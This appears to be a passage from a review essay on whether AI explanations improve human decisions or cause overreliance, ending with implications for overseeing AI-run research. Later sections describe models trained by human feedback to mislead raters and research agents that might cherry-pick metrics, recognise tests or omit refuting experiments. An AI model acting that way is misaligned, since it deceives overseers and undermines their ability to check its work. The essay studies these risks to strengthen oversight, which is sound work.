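When the AI gave explanations, results were better with feedback than without it, by 0.60 (0 to 0.94). When it gave none, feedback made no clear difference. The estimate of 0.30 for people who had both explanations and feedback comes from just 24 results and its interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether they achieved complementary performance. There is firmer evidence that joint performance was worse when people had explanations but no feedback.

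Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve joint performance only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. Their data can't establish this, because no study in the set randomly assigned whether people got feedback. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped people. In one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, people who got feedback and explanations did better on beer reviews than the AI or people alone. But so did the group that saw only a confidence score, and the AI was about as accurate as the participants, which leaves people more room to contribute.

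Berger and colleagues checked for such differences by adding to their analysis each characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, including whether people or the AI did better alone. The direction of the results held. But with only ten feedback studies, these adjustments can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other differences between those studies and the rest.

Feedback also doesn't reliably stop explanations from making people more likely to accept wrong advice. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. gave participants feedback after every decision, and explanations still had this effect, though in Bansal et al. it appeared on only two of three tasks. Neither experiment had a group without feedback, so the harm might have been greater without it.

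Feedback could still plausibly help, by teaching people to spot signs of error in explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* disputes Fok and Weld's claim that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the answer. An explanation could also serve as a statistical clue, if some feature of it is more common when the AI is wrong. For example, an AI that reads medical scans might tend to highlight several scattered areas when it makes a mistake. A doctor would first have to learn this pattern, for instance from outcome feedback, but could then use it without being able to verify any particular diagnosis.

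Berger and colleagues point out that feedback has to be accurate and reasonably quick for this to work. They also note that most of the studies reported only average performance over all trials, which may understate how much people had learned by the end. In three studies with data on each trial, people learned to side with a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals.

### Weaknesses in the experiments

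#### Long runs of similar decisions

Many experiments give people 20 to 50 similar cases in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested whether this makes people complacent. They asked 47 participants to work out people's professions from 50 short biographies, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In each group, some saw highlighted words and others saw only the AI's answer.

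Each set of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track how overreliance changed over time. According to their statistical model, people who did everything in one session accepted about 47% of wrong predictions in the first set and 60% in the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

Short sessions didn't reduce overreliance, as they should have if long sessions were causing it, and by one analysis people in the short sessions overrelied more. But this may not have been a fair test, since participants complained about the number of sessions. People might also come to trust an AI more as they use it, however the work is divided. If so, the same would happen in a real job.

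Complacency would raise overreliance both with and without explanations, so by itself it wouldn't create a difference between the groups. It could still distort the comparison if tired people respond to explanations differently from alert ones. In the short sessions, overreliance rose over time among people who saw highlights and fell slightly among those who didn't, but with only 47 people split into four groups, this is at most weak evidence.

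#### Paid crowdworkers

People who earn a few cents per answer have little reason to examine an explanation. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, crowdworkers using AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.29. For other participants the shortfall was 0.14, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did (p < 0.001).

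The absolute rates of overreliance in crowdsourced experiments may therefore not apply to professionals. The finding that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive is harder to dismiss, because Khanna and colleagues found the same with medical students whose answers determined a donation to patients.

#### Simulated AIs that are often wrong

Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. This lets them control the errors, and they usually include many because they need wrong recommendations to measure overreliance. The AI was wrong on 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and half of the exam problems.

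Current systems make far fewer mistakes on many tasks than the AIs in these experiments. People have good reason to stay alert when every fourth recommendation is wrong, but they may stop checking when only one in 200 is. If so, these experiments understate the share of a very accurate AI's errors that people accept, though such an AI also makes fewer errors. Errors invented for an experiment, such as the path through a wall in the maze experiments, may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

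#### Missing comparison groups

Haag found 235 reports of experiments that tested a relevant type of explanation and measured how well people did the task. Of these, 82 had neither a group without AI nor a recommendation-only group, so Haag left them out. Many others, like the meal experiment, had a group without AI but no recommendation-only group.

#### Small samples

The 68 comparisons in Haag's main analysis averaged about 113 people each, or fewer than 60 per group. An experiment of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.5 or larger. For the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group.

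A typical experiment that finds "no effect of explanations" therefore can't rule out an effect as small as the pooled one. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, because only a large estimate can pass the significance test. If journals favor such findings, the published average will be too high. Haag tested for this and found no sign of it, but both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found that smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI over people working alone.

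#### Inconsistent measures

Raees and Papangelis found three different views of appropriate reliance in their 22 studies, and no view was used in more than ten of them. The same label can cover different results. In the used-car experiment, written rationales raised Mishra and colleagues' overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with a single verdict and 3.8 points with separate ones, but people did not reject wrong advice more often. A reader who saw only the score could easily conclude that rationales helped people tell right advice from wrong, a conclusion the researchers warn against.

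### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

If an AI is usually right and a person can't tell when it isn't, the person does best to accept its advice, even though some of it will be wrong. Accepting that wrong advice has been counted here as a failure.

The meta-analyses partly support this argument. In the 2024 analysis, when the AI was better than people at the task, the two together did much worse than the AI alone (−0.54, from −0.71 to −0.37), so people would have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's advice. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (0.46, from 0.28 to 0.65).

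Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, less than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

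Guo and colleagues make the argument precise by using an ideal decision-maker who always picks the answer more likely to be right. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews, this decision-maker would have gained little from knowing the participants' own answers in addition to the AI's advice. Following the AI nearly every time was close to the best possible strategy, so an explanation that increased acceptance moved people closer to that strategy.

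This defense of overreliance works less well for Bansal and colleagues' law school questions, where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Guo and colleagues found that these participants sided with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But this lowered their accuracy very little, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. Most of the lost accuracy came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

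The argument also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally costly. Suppose that in a yes-or-no decision, accepting a wrong recommendation does L times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the recommendation is right with probability p, accepting it does less harm on average only when

p > L / (1 + L).

If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a right one, a person should accept any recommendation that is more likely right than wrong. If accepting a wrong one is 19 times as bad, the recommendation has to be at least 95% likely to be right. An AI that is right 90% of the time would be accurate enough to follow in the first case but not in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping a person involved to prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

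Even when deferring to the AI is sensible, that doesn't justify the explanation. If the AI deserves to be followed because of its track record, a person could learn this from its accuracy rate. An explanation that merely persuades would also make people more likely to accept a poor AI's advice. Fok and Weld argue that when explanations work by inducing blind trust, it is naive to think the person is providing meaningful oversight. An organization could then get the same results more cheaply by letting the AI decide alone.

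Deferring to an AI may also cause people to miss errors they could have caught. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to stop contributing their own judgment, in several clinical case studies. A doctor who defers on every case will usually be right to defer, but will also do so in the few cases where the doctor's own judgment was better.

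## What the findings imply for people who oversee AI research

No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanations help people who supervise research done by AI. In the closest study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged AI safety research from honest research. But a person had done the research, and every auditor received AI-written audits, so the study doesn't show what effect explanations have. Advice for overseers therefore has to be inferred from experiments on other tasks.

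The question is becoming more pressing because leading AI developers plan to automate AI research, as Shenoy and colleagues note. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, reports that almost all of them require a person to approve something, such as a hypothesis before a laboratory test or a draft before submission. Like the participants in these experiments, the overseer must then decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation, which usually comes with reasons.

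### Judging work that is hard to check

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising an AI that may know more than its supervisor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that gave people 100 multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that often got such questions wrong. One group answered specialist exam questions. Another answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

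| | Specialist exam questions | Questions about long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People working with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model did alone. But the researchers revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody can do for an overseer of new research. They also left out the best performer in each group of five, so the figures for people come from only four participants per task. Participants were also overconfident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had 99% confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

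*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed these data and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if they had talked with the model for more than one turn. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, but it doesn't require the person to spot the model's errors, and it will stop working once the model knows everything the person knows.

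Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics few participants knew: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In one, 192 people answered questions before and after chatting with a model that was right exactly 75% of the time. After the chat, they were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, though in an unplanned analysis these people did better on questions the model got wrong.

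In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also saw its suggestions for what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, compared with 75% for GPT-4 itself. People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that conscientious reviewers with more time will catch most errors. But the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning misled people, because everyone saw it.

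### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success by withholding the AI's conclusions. They asked online raters to fact-check text written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of its output, and one group saw none of it. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. Its verdicts were right on about 60% of them.

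Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence scored 79.3% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. On the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, they scored 64.0%, no worse than the unaided raters' 61.5%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm. The reasoning therefore seems to have made wrong verdicts more persuasive, although directly comparing raters who saw the reasoning with those who saw only the verdict would be a stronger test.

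The benefit of quoted evidence didn't last. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, they found the raters had become much better at checking facts without help. Quoted evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the AI's full output, which included its reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered it. Experienced overseers might likewise gain less from assistance than newcomers, and lose more from persuasive assistance.

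*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of questions, from graduate-level science to detecting deception. Participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the AI was least sure, this raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The paper describes this pattern as overreliance. But participants did no worse on the AI's errors than they had without help, so the result is better evidence that the explanations failed to expose errors than that they made people accept more of them.

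AI assistance has also worked well on at least one professional task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviews of whether lawsuits met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to the suit. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from the mistakes they accepted. The study compared assisted with unassisted reviewers, so it provides little evidence about explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that people who review an AI's work will usually approve its errors.

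### Models trained to win approval

Developers commonly train language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If raters can't tell convincing errors from right answers, this training may reward the errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared two small models before and after such training. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The answers about stories came with an argument.

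After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people accepted many more of their errors. Acceptance of wrong answers about stories rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Acceptance of faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models sometimes invented supporting evidence, and their faulty programs more often passed the simple tests that reviewers tried.

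These results may have little bearing on normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the ICLR Blogposts site, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults in the setup. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model could rarely have worked out the right answer, and the system that scored its answers never saw the stories. Under those conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers without becoming more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three training setups and didn't repeat the experiment with people.

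Wen and colleagues' experiment is still good evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and that people then miss more of its errors. It is not yet known how often this happens when the training works as intended. It seems most likely on tasks where raters can't check the answers, which include much of research.

### Critiques instead of justifications

An AI can also explain what may be wrong with a piece of work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They tested it on code written by ChatGPT, in which they had paid programmers to hide bugs. The AI critic caught substantially more of these bugs than other paid programmers, who typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example.

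The critic also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and included fewer false or trivial complaints than the critic did. A critique is unlikely to make someone accept a wrong answer by arguing for it, but its false alarms can cause underreliance. A critique that finds nothing might also reassure people too much.

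People overseeing research must also decide which problems matter. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two cases in which AI agents ran research projects and received reviews from AI systems. The reviews mentioned many of the same weaknesses as human experts, but they listed the most damaging ones, such as hand-picked and artificial examples, among many minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight and made too much of a favorable verdict from one lenient reviewing tool. An overseer who reads such a review still needs the expertise to recognize which complaint is serious enough to justify rejecting the paper.

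### How an overseer's position differs

Most participants in the experiments were amateurs, while people who oversee AI research usually know the field. Their expertise should reduce overreliance, since people tend to contribute most when they are better at the task than the AI. But this protection is limited. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment gave up right answers after misreading citations, and an overseer's advantage shrinks as the AI improves. A researcher may also know one part of a project well but have to trust the AI on the statistics or the software.

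Following a highlighted path through a maze takes seconds, but repeating a research experiment can take weeks and a great deal of computing time. By the cost-benefit rule from the maze experiments, if an AI is right 95% of the time, a check that catches every error is worthwhile only when an undetected error would do harm equivalent to more than 20 times the effort of the check. A week-long replication would have to guard against more than 20 weeks of wasted work or equivalent harm. The effort of checking therefore pushes overseers toward accepting results and treating a plausible explanation as a substitute for a check.

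A high volume of results also makes overseers more likely to accept wrong ones. AI agents can produce results faster than people can read them, which leaves reviewers less time for each. In the experiment where people classified 50 biographies in one sitting, they spent less time on each biography and accepted more wrong predictions as they went on. Overseers may have more time per item, but the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had 20 minutes per question and still did no better than GPT-4.

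Overseers also get little feedback on whether the AI's advice was right. A crowdworker may learn within seconds that a recommendation was wrong, while an error in a research result may be discovered years later or never. This lack of feedback should increase overreliance too, though the evidence that feedback helps comes mostly from comparing different experiments.

The last difference is that modern explanations, unlike the bar charts and highlighted words of the early experiments, come from models often trained to win human approval. This training probably makes their errors harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues found that preference training made a model's errors harder for AI judges to detect, which is consistent with this, but neither their study nor Wen and colleagues' measured the effect on people who review research.

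Four of the five differences therefore suggest more overreliance than in the experiments, and the fifth, expertise, suggests less. More overreliance wouldn't necessarily mean that explanations do more harm, because overseers who are short of time and feedback may accept more wrong results whether or not the AI explains them. Only the difficulty of checking results and training for approval give a specific reason to expect explanations to be more misleading in research than elsewhere.

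### Proofs and open-ended claims

How much an overseer has to rely on explanations depends on the kind of result. For example, people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof passes, a reviewer doesn't need to find the argument convincing or even read it. This is close to the verification that Fok and Weld consider necessary for an explanation to be useful, except that a computer does it.

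People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that involves subtraction may therefore mean something different from what a mathematician would assume, and Lean will still accept a valid proof of it. Checking a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it takes expertise, and an AI's plain-language summary could mislead a reviewer who doesn't read the original.

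If an AI system writes 700 mathematical papers and supplies Lean proofs for 300 of them, someone has to check the other 400 by reading them. At one paper a week, this would take one mathematician nearly eight years. A human reader can also easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, an error that would make Lean reject the proof.

A claim that a new training method makes a model safer has no equivalent check. Suppose an AI agent reports that a method cut the rate of deceptive answers from 8% to 3%. If an overseer reruns the code and gets 3% again, this shows that the agent didn't invent the number, but not that the model has become more honest. The test questions may have been too similar to the training examples, or the model may have learned to recognize tests. The agent might also have tried ten ways of measuring deception and reported the one that improved.

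Many of these problems are omissions, which participants in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed much less often than contradictions. A well-written research report may contain no false sentences and still leave out the experiment that would have refuted its conclusion. Reading the report more carefully won't reveal the omission unless the reader already has an idea of which experiments the agent should have run.

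### When a missed error costs more than a rejected result

In the invented example at the beginning, explanations raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 85% to 90% and of wrong ones from 40% to 55%. The table below applies these rates to 2,000 research results from an AI that is right 95% of the time.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right results rejected, out of 1,900 | 285 | 190 |
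| Wrong results accepted, out of 100 | 40 | 55 |

Explanations save 95 right results from rejection and let through 15 more wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this is a clear improvement. If accepting a wrong result costs L times as much as rejecting a right one, explanations do net harm when 15 × L > 95, or when L is more than about 6.3. In general, for explanations that raise both acceptance rates, the threshold is

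L > [p × (rise in acceptance of right results)] / [(1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong results)],

where p is the probability that the AI is right. With the same acceptance rates, the threshold is about 1.3 for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 33 for one that is right 99% of the time. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors for an explanation to disguise, so explanations do net harm only if each error is more serious. In practice, the acceptance rates probably wouldn't stay the same.

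The threshold varies widely between experiments. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, written explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and of wrong answers by about 34, compared with access to the full article. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is then about 3.9. The one-sided rationales tested by Palod and colleagues raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8, which gives a threshold of about 68 at the same accuracy, though both differences could be due to chance. Nobody has measured these rates for people overseeing research.

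The harm from accepting a wrong result, relative to rejecting a right one, depends on what happens to rejected results. In the example without explanations, overseers reject 345 results, 285 of which are right, so discarding them all would be wasteful. If someone checks rejected results again, rejecting a right one only adds the time for that second check. Accepting a false claim that a model is safe could do thousands of times more harm than the lost time, while accepting a minor error in an exploratory experiment might do less. An explanation that mainly persuades could therefore be useful for routine results but harmful for safety claims from the same AI.

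### Measures for overseers

#### Forming a judgment first

An overseer could read the question, the method and the raw results, and write down what the results seem to show before reading the AI's interpretation. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that researchers form their own interpretation before consulting an AI for alternatives, but this recommendation is not an experimental finding.

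Experiments on other tasks give the idea moderate support. In the meal experiment, people accepted the AI's wrong ingredient less often under cognitive forcing, and physicians in the dermatology experiment deferred less when they answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis and rationale. In the face-matching experiment, however, people who answered first agreed with more of the AI's errors, because they had made many of the same mistakes. The measure takes time, so it makes most sense for results that would do serious harm if they were wrong. It also works only if the AI hasn't already shaped the material. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that reviewers may anchor on an agent's framing, and an agent that selects which results to show has framed them before the overseer starts reviewing.

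#### Pointing to evidence that people can check

Making AI claims easier to check is the measure with the best experimental support. Highlighted paths helped in the maze experiments, matching paragraphs exposed errors better than written explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment, and quoted evidence helped Jain and colleagues' raters until they became more skilled. An AI research report could link each claim to the relevant lines of code, the experiment's complete output and a command that reruns the analysis. It could also list every experiment the agent ran, including failed ones. A complete log kept by the computer system, instead of by the agent, would make some omissions visible.

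Such links work best for simple facts. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, a few matching paragraphs seemed to help less with answers that combined several points, as most research conclusions do. Asking the AI to argue both for and against its result may help with such conclusions, but the evidence is weaker. Recchia and colleagues' encouraging result came from an unplanned analysis. When Jain and colleagues showed raters arguments for both sides, the raters did no worse than unaided people when the AI's verdict was wrong, but no better when it was right.

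#### Planting errors

An organization can't count the errors its overseers miss unless it knows where some errors are. It could insert mistakes into a small share of AI reports, record how many the overseers accept, and remove those reports before anyone uses them. McAleese and colleagues used planted bugs to compare reviewers. Planting errors doesn't by itself reduce overreliance, although overseers who expect them may look harder.

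Testing overseers with 50 planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often they accept them. If they accept 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. In McAleese and colleagues' study, the bugs that programmers inserted were harder to spot, and more severe on average, than the natural ChatGPT bugs that reviewers had already caught.

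The same method could supply the missing experiment on explanations. An organization would randomly choose which reports include the AI's argument for its conclusion, and compare how often overseers accept the planted errors with and without it. It would need about 170 judgments of planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 40% to 55%. It would need more if some overseers are much more careful than others. It would also have to record how often overseers accept sound reports, because overseers who reject everything would catch every planted error.

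#### Repeating a random sample

Overseers can't replicate everything, but they can pick some accepted results at random and have someone redo them from scratch, without the agent's code or conclusions. The case for this is statistical, since no experiment has tested whether it reduces overreliance. If 5% of accepted results are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain at least one wrong result about 64% of the time, and a sample of 59 will about 95% of the time. Replication also gives overseers some of the outcome feedback they otherwise lack.

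Checking only the results the AI is unsure about takes less work but misses its confident errors. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of raters, who were given quoted evidence. This approach was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, and people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. But the published figures imply that more than half of the AI's errors were among the confident verdicts, which no person reviewed. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' experiment, the AI's confidence on the deception-detection tasks did not indicate whether it was right. A random sample of results to check would include confident errors in proportion to how common they are.

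Even a full replication can miss a flaw in the design, because repeating a biased test will give the same biased answer. The person redoing the work therefore needs to be free to choose a different test.

### Whether overseers can judge without explanations

A serious objection to applying these experiments to research is that an overseer who gets only the AI's conclusion may be unable to judge it at all. In most of the experiments, participants had the complete case, such as an X-ray or a used-car listing, and the explanation was an addition. But a claim that a new training method makes a model more honest means almost nothing without an account of what the AI did.

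Palod and colleagues' experiment with hard exam problems comes closest to this situation. People who saw only the answer did barely better than guessing, and those who also saw a reasoning trace, or arguments for and against the answer, did slightly better. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think people would judge better with less information.

Fok and Weld also limit their theory to decisions about accepting single answers. They acknowledge that a faithful account of how an AI reasons may help people debug it or predict how well it will handle new cases. Overseers of AI research have these tasks too, because they decide how much to trust the system as well as whether to accept a result. For example, a reasoning trace might show that an agent changed its measure of success after seeing the data. This could be the most important fact about the project,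 and the final report might not mention it.

The experiments suggest showing overseers the record of what the AI did before showing them its argument for the conclusion. They give little reason to provide overseers with less information. Some overseers will still be unable to tell a sound result from an unsound one. Their approval provides little protection, with or without an explanation, so the organization has to replicate the result, check it by machine, or treat it as unverified.
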